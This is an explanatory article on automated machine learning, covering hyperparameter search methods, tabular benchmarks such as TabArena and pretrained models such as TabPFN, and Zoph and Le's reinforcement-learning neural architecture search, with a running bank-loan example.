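# Automated machine learning (AutoML): how systems search for and tune other models, and where people must still oversee them

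## What does automated machine learning automate, and how is the search set up?

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses programs to make the design choices involved in building a machine-learning model, which is a rule for prediction that a computer works out from examples. Before the computer can start, someone has to pick a learning method, set its options and, for a neural network, lay out its parts. Engineers long did this by trial and error. An AutoML system runs the trials itself by building many versions of the model, measuring how well each one performs and keeping the best. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, define the field broadly as the automation of every step from cleaning the data to designing the network, though most working systems have covered much less.

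*A literature review on automated machine learning* (Alcobaça and de Carvalho, 2025) traces AutoML to 1976, when the computer scientist John Rice asked which algorithm is likely to perform best on a new problem. In 1989 Miller and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines designs, to propose neural networks, the earliest case known to Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search*. *Automated Deep Learning*, by Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, dates the modern period from the 2013 release of Auto-WEKA, a tool that chose a learning method and its settings together. The field drew wide attention in late 2016 and 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to design competitive networks. Large companies released commercial AutoML products in 2017 and 2018. On 6 August 2026 the founders of automl.org closed the site, which had opened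 in 2014 to serve a workshop. By then the field had its own conference, textbooks and industrial products, and Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues (2026), in *Thank You, and Farewell*, wrote that a single laboratory's website was "no longer the right container" for it.

### One project from start to finish

A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default might start with a table of 100,000 past loans. Each row is one loan, with columns for details such as income, existing debts and occupation, and a last column for whether the borrower repaid. Turning this table into a working model takes several stages, and AutoML has traditionally automated only some of them.

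| Stage | What the bank has to settle | Traditional AutoML coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | What counts as a default, over what period, and which kind of error costs more | None |
| Preparing the data | How to fill gaps, how to turn occupations into numbers, which columns to keep | Partial: routine clean-up and column selection |
| Choosing a method | Logistic regression, decision trees, a neural network or something else | Full |
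| Setting hyperparameters | The options of the chosen method | Full |
| Training | Little: the learning method does the work | Full, as a step inside the search |
| Checking | Which measure to use, and whether the result is good enough to act on | The system computes the measure; people choose it and judge the result |
| Deploying and monitoring | How the model connects to the loan desk, and when it has gone out of date | Little |

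The empty first row has the largest consequences. Suppose the bank defines a default as one missed payment, while nearly all its losses come from borrowers who stop paying altogether. An AutoML system will find an excellent predictor of missed payments, and its results will not reveal the mistake. In a survey last revised in 2022, Dong and colleagues sorted research on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) by stage and labelled automated problem formulation an "unexplored area". *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) describes the same limit in Auto-WEKA and its successor auto-sklearn, which excel at choosing among options that somebody specified in advance but cannot reason about a new way to pose the problem.

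Systems built on language models have since started preparing data and writing code. But in the simplest group, which *AgentX* (2026) calls pipeline automation, people still largely specify the task, the measure of success and the overall procedure.

### Weights, hyperparameters and the three sets of data

Logistic regression is about the simplest method the bank could try. It multiplies each column by a number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. These numbers are the model's weights, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the past loans as closely as possible.

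Other numbers stay fixed during training. One is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the model from fitting random quirks of the training sample. Another, in methods that learn by small steps, is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Somebody has to choose these settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. In *Hyperparameter Optimization*, Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) describe weights as an output of the learning procedure and hyperparameters as an input to it.

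Each method has its own hyperparameters. A decision tree, which sorts loans by a series of yes-or-no questions, has a minimum number of loans that a group must contain before the tree can split it again. A neural network needs an architecture, meaning the operations it contains and the connections between them. Architecture can be treated as another set of hyperparameters, and AutoML applied to it is called neural architecture search (NAS). White and colleagues note that NAS techniques often differ substantially from those for ordinary hyperparameters, because an architecture is a graph of connected parts rather than a single number like a learning rate. Some hyperparameters also apply only when others take certain values. For example, a network has a third-layer width to set only if it has at least three layers.

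These choices can determine how well a system performs. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on hyperparameters that another program tuned. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) report that tuning AlphaGo's search through possible future moves raised its win rate from 50% to 66.5% in games against itself.

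To compare settings fairly, the bank has to hold some loans back, because a model can do very well on the loans used to set its weights and badly on new ones, a failure called overfitting. The bank might randomly divide its 100,000 rows into 60,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Each design the search tries is called a candidate. The search fits each candidate's weights on the training set and compares the candidates on the validation set. The bank leaves the test set untouched until the search is over.

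The search selects the model that did best on the 20,000 validation loans, and some of that success may be luck. Its validation result therefore tends to overstate how well it will perform on new customers. A fair estimate requires a second held-back set of loans that played no part in training or selection.

With a small table, holding out a fifth of the rows leaves too few for training or too few for testing. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, five parts, trains the model five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the scores on the left-out parts. The average is steadier than a single score, but every candidate has to be trained five times.

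### The two-level problem

Training is already a search, since the computer looks for the weights with the lowest error. AutoML wraps a second search around it. White and colleagues write the combined problem for architectures as follows, and the same form serves for any hyperparameter:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a),\, a) \quad \text{such that} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_{w} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\, a)$$

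Here $a$ is a candidate design, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all allowed designs, $w$ is the weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that is larger the worse the predictions are. The right-hand part describes training, which finds the weights $w^*(a)$ that minimize the loss on the training set for a given design $a$. The left-hand part describes the outer search, which finds the design that, with its own best weights, has the smallest loss on the validation set.

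Choosing a model's design and weights together on the training data can remove the restraints meant to be placed on the model. Franceschi and colleagues show this with the regularisation penalty. Because the penalty adds to the training loss, minimising that loss over both the weights and the penalty always sets the penalty to the lowest value allowed, whatever the data. Judging the penalty on separate data avoids this.

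The search is slow because the two problems are nested, so evaluating each design in the outer problem requires a complete training run in the inner one. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. Training it from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures, takes more than two hours on one type of rented cloud machine, and that run evaluates only one design. The outer problem also tends to lack the features that make other optimisation problems tractable. There is usually no usable formula linking the settings to the result, so the search cannot calculate which changes would improve it. Two runs of the same design can give different results, and some settings vary continuously while others are choices from a list. People who run these searches therefore mostly want a reasonably good design soon and do not expect to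 find the best one.

The two levels can use different measures. Training works best with a loss that is quick to compute and changes smoothly as the weights change. The bank may care about a cruder measure, such as the money it loses on loans that the model would have approved. It can train the candidates on the smooth loss, then compare the finished ones by the money lost. The outer search tries to raise a number called the score (a loss becomes a score when its sign is reversed). Reinforcement learning specialists call this number the reward, and specialists in evolutionary methods call it fitness. For AlphaGo, the score was the share of games that a newly tuned version won against a version with fixed settings.

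### Search space, search strategy and performance estimation

Elsken and colleagues describe architecture searches by three components, and the description fits hyperparameter searches as well.

The search space is the set of all candidates the search may propose. For the bank, it could include logistic regression with any penalty between 0.00001 and 100,000, forests of 50 to 1,000 decision trees, and neural networks of up to six layers. People set these limits, and the search will never find a design outside them, however long it runs. According to White and colleagues, a small space of hand-picked options makes good designs easy to find, while a large space of primitive parts takes longer to search but makes it possible to find something new.

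A 2015 experiment, recounted by Franceschi and colleagues, illustrates how much the boundaries of the search matter. Yogatama and colleagues searched over seven hyperparameters of a logistic regression that classified Amazon reviews of electronics as positive or negative. Four of the seven controlled how the text was converted into numbers, for instance whether to drop very common words. The tuned model reached 91.56% accuracy, while two convolutional neural networks, which were far more elaborate and the best models available at the time, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. Franceschi and colleagues attribute the result partly to the search over text settings, because other researchers had fixed their text processing in advance.

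The search strategy is the rule for picking the next candidate. The simplest strategy picks at random. More advanced strategies use the scores of earlier candidates, and must balance refining the best design found so far against exploring untried regions. A strategy that focuses on one region too early may miss a better one.

Performance estimation is how the search scores each candidate. The simplest method is to train the candidate fully and measure it on the validation set. Faster methods train for less time, on fewer rows or with a smaller version of the model, and use the result to estimate how the candidate would score after full training.

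The three form a loop. The strategy picks a candidate from the space, the estimation step scores it, and the strategy uses that score to pick the next one, until time or money runs out. White and colleagues point to a large family of methods that combine picking and scoring in a single process by training one big network whose parts supply the weights for many candidate architectures at once.

### Why a search cannot try everything

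Suppose the bank settles on a neural network with six layers and allows five options for each layer. That gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible designs. If training and checking one design takes an hour, trying them all would take a single processor about 651 days. With seven layers it would take nearly nine years, and with twelve, close to 28,000 years. Some settings, such as the learning rate, can also take any value in a range, so no list could include every possible combination.

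*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) defines a small network building block with six connections, each of which carries one of five operations. The space was small enough for Dong and Yang to train all 15,625 versions on three image collections. They published the results so that other researchers could test a search strategy by looking up scores in a table. According to White and colleagues, common architecture spaces range from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰.

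The second and third components of the search, the strategy and the estimate, can each shorten the 651 days. A strategy that finds a good design after 100 one-hour trials takes about four days. Cutting each estimate from an hour to six minutes reduces the time for the whole list to about 65 days, and combining the faster estimate with the 100-trial strategy reduces it to ten hours.

Quick estimates usually understate how well a design would do after full training, which is harmless as long as the designs' ranking stays the same. Elsken and colleagues cite evidence that the ranking can change dramatically when the shortcut departs too far from full training. The search may then discard the best design because of a six-minute trial. The alternative is to train every candidate from scratch, but architecture searches that did so frequently needed thousands of GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics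 processor running for 24 hours).

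## How do systems choose and tune a learning method?

Suppose the bank has chosen a small neural network with five hyperparameters. The obvious way to set them is grid search, which trains a model for every combination of a few listed values. With three values for each hyperparameter, that takes 3⁵, or 243, training runs. If the learning rate is the only setting that matters much, those 243 runs will have tested only three values of it.

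Random search draws new values for all five hyperparameters in every run, so the same 243 runs try 243 learning rates. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed experimentally and mathematically that random trials are more efficient than a grid, because most hyperparameters have little effect on the result. An engineer who knew which one mattered could put a fine grid on it and ignore the rest, but random search gets much the same coverage without that knowledge.

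In random search, each draw has a 5% chance of landing among the best 5% of settings. The chance that 60 draws all miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%, however many hyperparameters there are. But if the good settings fill only one part in ten thousand of the space, 60 draws will almost certainly miss them. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and colleagues (2011) found random search efficient enough for ordinary neural networks on several datasets but unreliable for deep belief networks, an early type of deep network. On the hardest of those problems, two methods that learned from earlier trials found significantly better results than anyone had reported before.

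### Using past trials to pick the next one

Bayesian optimisation is the best-known way of learning from earlier trials. It works in a loop:

1. Train the network with a few randomly drawn settings and record the validation scores.
2. Fit a surrogate model to these results. The surrogate is a quick statistical model that predicts the score from the settings and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
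3. Run the surrogate on many untried settings and pick the most promising one.
4. Train the network with that setting, add its score to the record and return to step 2.

A common surrogate is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar scores. For each untried setting, it predicts a mean score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. This uncertainty is small near settings the search has already tried and grows with distance from them.

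The usual measure of promise is expected improvement (EI). This is the average amount by which the new score would beat the best one so far, with a worse score counting as zero. If the surrogate's predictions follow a bell curve, the average works out as

$$\text{EI} = (\mu - \text{best})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - \text{best}}{\sigma}$$

Here $z$ is the gap between the predicted mean and the best score, in standard deviations. $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under that curve to the left of $z$, which equals the chance that the new score beats the best. A setting can have a high EI because its predicted mean is high or because its uncertainty is high.

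Suppose the best accuracy so far is 0.90 and the surrogate gives these predictions for two untried settings:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| Standard deviation | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| $z$ | 1 | −0.17 |
| Chance of beating 0.90 | 84% | 43% |
| Expected improvement | 0.0054 | 0.0096 |

The search tries B, even though B will probably score below the current best. A will probably gain about half a percentage point, and rarely more than one and a half, whereas B would reach 0.925 if it scored one standard deviation above its mean. If B scores only 0.87, the uncertainty around it shrinks, and the search will probably try A or something close to it next.

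Tree-structured Parzen estimators (TPE), which Bergstra and colleagues introduced in 2011, estimate which settings are likely given a good or bad score, rather than predicting the score from the settings. TPE splits the past trials into a good group, say the best fifth, and the rest, then estimates how common each value is in each group. If half of the good trials had a learning rate near 0.001, against a tenth of the others, the ratio is five to one. TPE proposes the settings with the highest ratio. The "tree" in the name refers to conditional hyperparameters. For example, TPE estimates a good width for a third layer only from trials in which the network had a third layer.

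The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) searches without predicting scores. It draws a batch of candidate settings from a normal distribution, ranks them by score and moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones. It also stretches the distribution in directions that have improved scores, so if accuracy improves when two settings rise together, later batches will tend to vary them together. A cluster of machines can train a whole batch at once, which suits large computing budgets. But CMA-ES handles choices from a list poorly, and it usually needs more trials than Bayesian optimisation.

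### Stopping poor candidates early

A search can also save money by spending less on each trial. Successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar popularised in 2016, gives every candidate a short training run and only the best ones a longer run. Suppose the bank draws 27 random settings, and full training takes 27 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In each round the bank keeps the best third and triples the training length:

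| Round | Settings still in the search | Epochs reached by each | Cost if runs restart | Cost if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | | | 108 epochs | 81 epochs |

Training all 27 settings in full would take 729 epochs, nine times as many as the version that resumes from saved weights.

The weak point is the first cut, since a network with a low learning rate might rank twentieth after one epoch and first after 27. Hyperband, which Li and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Hyperband*, hedges against this by running successive halving several times with different opening lengths. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the rule for the size of each run, or bracket. With at most $R$ epochs per setting and a reduction factor $\eta$,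 bracket $s$ starts with

$$n_s = \left\lceil \frac{(s_{\max}+1)\,\eta^s}{s+1} \right\rceil \ \text{settings, each trained for} \ \frac{R}{\eta^s} \ \text{epochs},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the number of times $R$ can be divided by $\eta$ before it reaches 1. For 27 epochs and a factor of 3, the four brackets start with 27 settings for one epoch, 12 for three epochs, 6 for nine and 4 for the full 27. The bracket of four is plain random search, so a slow starter that lands there gets its full run.

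This hedge guarantees that Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search, according to *DEHB* (2021). But Hyperband draws all its settings at random, without using earlier results, so Bayesian optimisation can overtake it in long searches. DEHB combines Hyperband's brackets with an evolutionary method that proposes the settings. Population-based training, another evolutionary method, changes hyperparameters while a network is still training.

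### Choosing the method and its settings together

The bank may not know that a neural network is the right choice. It could compare several methods at their default settings and tune the winner, but a method with poor defaults can still be the best one after tuning. *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Methods* (2020) recounts that early work on choosing algorithms did assume default settings. More recent research took on the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, known as CASH:

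$$(m^*, \lambda^*) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \lambda \in \Lambda_m} \ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_i(m, \lambda)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the list of methods, and $\Lambda_m$ is the set of settings that method $m$ allows. $\mathcal{L}_i(m, \lambda)$ is the validation loss on part $i$ in $K$-fold cross-validation, so the formula gives the pair of method and settings with the lowest average loss.

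Auto-WEKA made it practical to choose and tune a method together by treating the choice of method as one more hyperparameter. If the search picks a decision tree, for example, only the decision tree's own settings need tuning. *Auto-WEKA* (2012) describes a search with 786 dimensions, covering all the classification methods in WEKA, a free machine-learning toolkit. Its developers tried two optimisers and recommended SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimisation that uses a forest of decision trees as its surrogate. On 21 well-known datasets, Auto-WEKA often beat the standard ways of selecting and tuning a method, most clearly on the large datasets. *Auto-Model* (2019) objects that somebody must first program every method on the list, and that the combined search space becomes very large and complex.

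Auto-WEKA starts its search from scratch on each dataset. Auto-sklearn, which followed in 2015 and uses the scikit-learn library, has a warm start. It summarises the new table in numbers such as the count of rows and columns, the share of missing values and the balance between outcomes. It then finds earlier datasets with similar summaries and starts the Bayesian optimisation with the settings that worked best on them. For the bank, the first few trials might use the best settings from an earlier table of credit-card defaults. This helps most when the budget allows few trials, and it depends on whether the summary captures what makes two datasets alike.

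Auto-sklearn also combines models from its search into an ensemble, a weighted average of their predictions. Keeping only the best of 100 models would discard 99, some of them nearly as good and wrong about different borrowers. To build the ensemble, Auto-sklearn uses a procedure that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2004. At each step, the procedure adds whichever model most improves the average's validation score, and it may add the same model repeatedly. A model added in eight of 20 steps has a weight of 40%.

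AutoGluon, an open-source tool from Amazon, relies on ensembles even more heavily. It automates data preparation, model choice and tuning, and arranges its models in layers, as *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) describes. Second-layer models receive the first layer's predictions as inputs, a technique called stacking. A second-layer model can learn, for instance, to rely on the neural network for one kind of borrower and on the trees for another. The first layer's prediction for each loan has to come from a copy of the model trained without that loan. Otherwise, the second layer would learn to favour whichever model had memorised its training rows.

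### How much does tuning add on real tables?

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public leaderboard comparing methods for tabular data. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, because most of the others were duplicates, did not come from a real prediction task or had other defects. For each of 16 methods, they trained a default version and, where the method allowed tuning, 200 versions with random settings. They chose the best settings by eight-fold cross-validation and calculated the final scores on separate test data. In all, they trained about 25 million models.

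The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated method should win ten times out of eleven. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, September 2026) published these ratings. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are gradient-boosted trees, which build decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. RealMLP is a neural network for tables.

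| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Training time per 1,000 rows, default and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1178 | 1362 | 1404 | 2 s; 417 s |
| XGBoost | 1203 | 1329 | 1352 | 2 s; 693 s |
| CatBoost | 1355 | 1382 | 1394 | 6 s; 1,346 s |
| RealMLP | 1217 | 1401 | 1474 | 10 s; 2,951 s |

Tuned LightGBM should beat default LightGBM on about 74% of tasks, but training it takes roughly 200 times as much computation. CatBoost gains only 27 points from tuning, which is within the margin of error, so its users could reasonably keep the defaults. Tuning can change which method is best, which is why CASH chooses the method and its settings together. With default settings, CatBoost leads RealMLP by 138 points, but RealMLP catches up after tuning and is clearly ahead when an ensemble combines versions of it with different settings.

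Ensembles also changed the ranking in the original 2025 results. CatBoost led when each method could use only its single best setting, but three others overtook it when each could average several settings. An ensemble drawn from all the methods beat both every individual method and AutoGluon with four hours of training. When Erickson and colleagues replaced cross-validation with a single validation set, every method looked much worse and the ranking shifted in favour of methods that already average several models internally.

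TabArena cannot show whether Bayesian optimisation is worth the extra effort, because it tunes models only by random search over a fixed list of hyperparameter settings. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they chose the fixed list so that anyone could rebuild and test ensembles from the saved predictions.

### What do pretrained tabular models leave to tune?

The highest-rated methods on TabArena now need no tuning by the user. TabPFN is a neural network that Prior Labs trains once on a very large number of artificial tables. The bank would give it the past loans and the new applications together, and the network would predict the new outcomes in one pass without changing its weights. Language models use the same process, called in-context learning, to pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. The bank would not need to train a model, which removes most of the reason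 for an outer search.

On the official TabArena board of 10 June 2026, reproduced on Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* page, AutoGluon 1.5 led with a rating of 1695 after four hours of training per dataset. TabPFN-3 scored 1673 with default settings, a difference well within the margin of error. In September figures from Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 reached 1866 with default settings and the "extreme" mode of AutoGluon 1.6 reached 1737, though their margins of error overlap slightly. TabPFN-3.5 trained in under two seconds per 1,000 rows, and its rating implies it should beat a tuned and ensembled RealMLP about nine times in ten.

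Prior Labs ran the September comparison, and five of the seven people who wrote the TabArena paper are on the company's list of contributors to TabPFN-3.5. According to the 2025 paper, its team also included developers of AutoGluon, RealMLP and an earlier TabPFN. The leaderboard is therefore not independent of the products it ranks, although the code and datasets are public, so others can check the results.

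The most useful evidence about the limits of these models comes from *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the same circle. They point out that TabArena always splits its data at random, as the bank in Section 1 did with its loans. A bank that will use its model on next year's applicants should train on older loans and test on newer ones. A bank entering a new country should hold out whole countries for testing, which the paper calls a grouped split. Purucker and colleagues assembled 142 datasets with splits that match the intended use. They then compared three pretrained models at default settings with eight conventional methods, each tuned over 25 random settings.

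Pretrained models were significantly better than everything else on half of the datasets and matched the best conventional method on another fifth. They clearly lost on 42 datasets. Purucker and colleagues found only two dataset properties that were significantly associated with a poor rank for the pretrained models, which were having more than 100,000 training rows and using a grouped split. Splitting by time made no significant difference after they accounted for size. The bank's 60,000 training rows are below that threshold, but a larger lender might exceed it. TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps, but even in Prior Labs' own tests, tuned ensembles of neural networks stayed ahead on the large and the grouped datasets.

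Comparisons from outside this group are harder to interpret. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) at Huawei Cloud and Peking University ran eight models on up to 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner. They used only default settings, so their study doesn't show how much tuning helps, and they used a version of TabPFN limited to 10,000 rows. They selected datasets with a language model and automatic rules, whereas Erickson and colleagues checked their pool by hand and rejected about 95% of it. In *Tabular Models Benchmark*, Kalelioğlu (2026) tested 13 models on 19 datasets for the analyst firm AIMultiple and placed TabPFN-3.5 third, behind LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular and far ahead of all the boosted trees. But the same test ranked XGBoost below logistic regression, which is odd enough that the ranking deserves little weight until others repeat it.

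Users of pretrained models still have to choose which model to use, since even the strongest family loses on a good share of datasets. AutoGluon now includes pretrained models among its candidates, which is probably why *FlexTab* (2026) reports that one hour of AutoGluon 1.5 in its "extreme" mode did slightly better than four hours in an older mode. Users also have to choose how many passes to average. TabPFN-3.5-Fast, a smaller version, scores 1703 points with one pass and 1780 when it averages four passes over reshuffled copies of the table.

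Data preparation can matter more than the choice of method or its tuning. In one experiment, Purucker and colleagues kept a column they had previously dropped, which identified each row's group, such as the hospital it came from. This substantially changed the ranking of the methods, and TabPFN-2.6 did much better. They recommend that future searches treat such preparation steps as settings to tune.

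Much of the remaining tuning has moved to the developers. Prior Labs changed the artificial tables it uses to train TabPFN-3.5 to include more grouped data, more columns and more categories per column, all of which earlier versions had handled poorly. Users inherit those choices. Predictions are slower, taking 0.44 seconds per 1,000 rows on a graphics processor against 0.04 for a tuned CatBoost. The free licence covers only research and testing, so the bank could try TabPFN-3.5 on its own past loans but would need a commercial licence before using the predictions to approve or refuse an applicant.

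## How does reinforcement learning design a neural network?

The methods for tuning settings usually start from a fixed list, but a network's architecture gains new choices with every layer. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network to generate the design of another, one choice at a time, so the list of choices could be as long as the design required. They trained the first network by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of correct actions, so it suits architecture design, where nobody knows the best network in advance.

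### The controller and its reward

Zoph and Le first designed image classifiers for CIFAR-10. The candidates were convolutional networks, whose layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture to detect patterns such as edges. In the basic version, the search repeated these steps:

1. The writing network, called the controller, gave a probability to each allowed filter height (1, 3, 5 or 7) for the first layer and drew one at random according to those probabilities.
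2. With that choice as an input, it drew a filter width in the same way, and then the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64).
3. It did the same for each further layer. It also decided which earlier layers should have a skip connection, a direct link that carries a layer's output past the layers in between.
4. The system built the finished design, trained it for 50 epochs on 45,000 pictures and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others.
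5. That accuracy set the reward, and the controller's weights shifted to make the choices in good designs likelier and those in poor designs less likely.

The controller was a small recurrent network with two layers of 35 units. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items. Zoph and Le started the controller on six-layer designs and allowed two more layers after every 1,600 networks. A 15-layer design requires 45 choices of filter size and number, plus 105 yes-or-no decisions about skip connections. The filter choices alone allow 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, designs.

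The last step needs a special rule, because the search cannot calculate how a different filter width would change the accuracy. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, which needs only the slope of the controller's own probabilities. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (R_k - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log P\big(a_{k,t} \mid a_{k,1}, \dots, a_{k,t-1};\, \theta\big)$$

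Here $\theta$ is the controller's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, $m$ is the number of designs in the batch, and $T$ is the number of choices in each design. The term $a_{k,t}$ is choice $t$ in design $k$, and $P$ is the probability the controller gave that choice, given the earlier choices in that design. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log P$ is the direction to move the weights to make the choice more likely. $R_k$ is the reward for design $k$, and the baseline $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The update therefore makes a design's choices more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below.

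### One update by hand

Suppose the controller only has to choose a filter width, 3 or 5, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It stores one adjustable number per option, and the difference between the two numbers sets the probabilities. It draws width 3, and the network trained with that width earns a reward of 0.90 against a baseline of 0.85. The step size is 1.

For the option drawn, the slope of $\log P$ is 1 minus its probability, or 0.5. For the other option it is minus that option's probability, or −0.5. Multiplying both by the margin of 0.05 raises the number for width 3 by 0.025 and lowers the number for width 5 by the same amount. The gap is now 0.05, so the new probability of width 3 is

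$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.05}} \approx 0.5125$$

A complete training run has therefore moved one probability by 1.25 percentage points. If the controller drew width 3 every time and always beat the baseline by 0.05, the probability would reach 90% after about 100 networks. In a real search, the baseline rises as the designs improve, which shrinks the margin.

A larger step size would speed up learning, but it would also magnify the effect of chance. In the same calculation without a baseline, drawing width 3 would raise its probability to 0.71, but drawing width 5 would also raise its probability, to 0.69, even though it scored only 0.80. Whichever width was drawn first would become much more likely to be drawn again. With the baseline, the score of 0.80 correctly lowers the probability of width 5 to 0.4875.

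A real design also involves dozens of choices that share one reward. If a network scores well because of its skip connections, the update also favours a poor filter width in its third layer. Only an average over many networks can separate the good choices from those that merely accompanied them, so Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks for the CIFAR-10 search. They ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight designs at a time and averaging the results, which gave only about 1,600 batches.

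The reward was the cube of the validation accuracy, which widens the differences between good networks. For example, accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85 become rewards of 0.729 and 0.614, more than doubling the gap.

### What did the first search find?

Zoph and Le ran the CIFAR-10 search under several sets of rules and compared the best networks it found with the best hand-designed networks of 2016, including versions of DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers.

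| Network | Test error | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Search over filters and skip connections | 5.50% | 4.2 million |
| Search that also chose strides (how far a filter moves at each step) | 6.01% | 2.5 million |
| Search with two pooling layers, which shrink the picture | 4.47% | 7.1 million |
| The same design with 40 more filters in every layer | 3.65% | 37.4 million |
| DenseNet | 3.74% | 27.2 million |
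| DenseNet-BC, a later version | 3.46% | 25.6 million |

People contributed a good deal to the headline result of 3.65%. The search's own design had an error rate of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le lowered to 3.65% by widening every layer. They had also set the positions of the pooling layers and grouped the layers into blocks of three to keep the search space manageable, and they tuned the learning rate and a few other settings by grid search afterwards. When they let the controller also choose strides, the result was slightly worse. They did not regard DenseNet-BC as an exact comparison, because it saves weights with a type of layer that their networks lacked.

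Removing all the skip connections from the 5.50% network raised its error to 7.97%, while connecting every layer to every other gave 5.56%. The controller had evidently learned that skip connections help, but its pattern was hardly better than using them all.

A second search designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent language model applies again at each word. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, the best model reached a perplexity of 62.4, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it had to pick the next word from 62 equally likely ones. The previous record was 66.0, set by a model with 24 million weights, while the new model had 54 million. A version with 25 million weights reached 64.0, so the gain at a similar size was 2 points rather than 3.6. It also ran more than twice as fast as the earlier model.

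The new cell also worked on a task it was not designed for. Zoph and Le put it into Google's translation system, which engineers had tuned for an older cell, and the translations improved by 0.5 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. They also compared reinforcement learning with random search on the Penn Treebank task. Reinforcement learning's best cell was better than random search's, and its top cells were much better on average.

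The search used 800 GPUs at once, but the 2016 paper doesn't say how long it ran, and later sources disagree. White and colleagues say two weeks, and Elsken and colleagues say three to four weeks. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) says 28 days. Zoph and Le worked on both papers, so 28 days is probably the most reliable figure. It implies 22,400 GPU days, twice the total for a two-week search.

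### From whole networks to a repeated cell

Engineers had long built image networks by repeating a few patterns of layers. In their 2017 paper, Zoph and colleagues therefore had the controller design one such pattern, called a cell, instead of a whole network, which reduced the computation needed. They then stacked copies of the best cell to form the network. The copies share a layout, but each has its own weights.

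A cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it. The controller then fills in five blocks by making five choices for each:

- two inputs, from the earlier cells or from blocks already in this cell
- an operation to apply to each input, from a list of 13 such as a 3×3 filter or a pooling step
- a way to combine the two results, by adding them or by placing them side by side.

The controller designs two cells in this way. The normal cell keeps the picture's height and width, and the reduction cell halves them. The two cells require 50 choices in total, however deep the final network is. Those choices still allow about 10³⁵ designs, by White and colleagues' count.

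Because the cells do not depend on the size of the picture, a team can search for them on small pictures and use them in networks for large ones. Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10, where pictures are 32 pixels wide, and then reused only the layout of the cells for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They stacked more cells, set the number of cells and filters by hand, and trained all the weights from scratch.

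The search trained 20,000 small networks for 20 epochs each, then trained the best 250 fully to pick a winner. Zoph and colleagues replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer rule that limits how far one update can shift the controller, because PPO was faster and more stable. The search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU days. A comparison table in *SNAS* (2018) lists 1,800 GPU days, which fits the 450 GPUs mentioned in the 2017 paper's appendix. The earlier search took 22,400 GPU days, about eleven times as many, but on older GPUs. Allowing for the difference in hardware, Zoph and colleagues estimated that the new method was about seven times as efficient.

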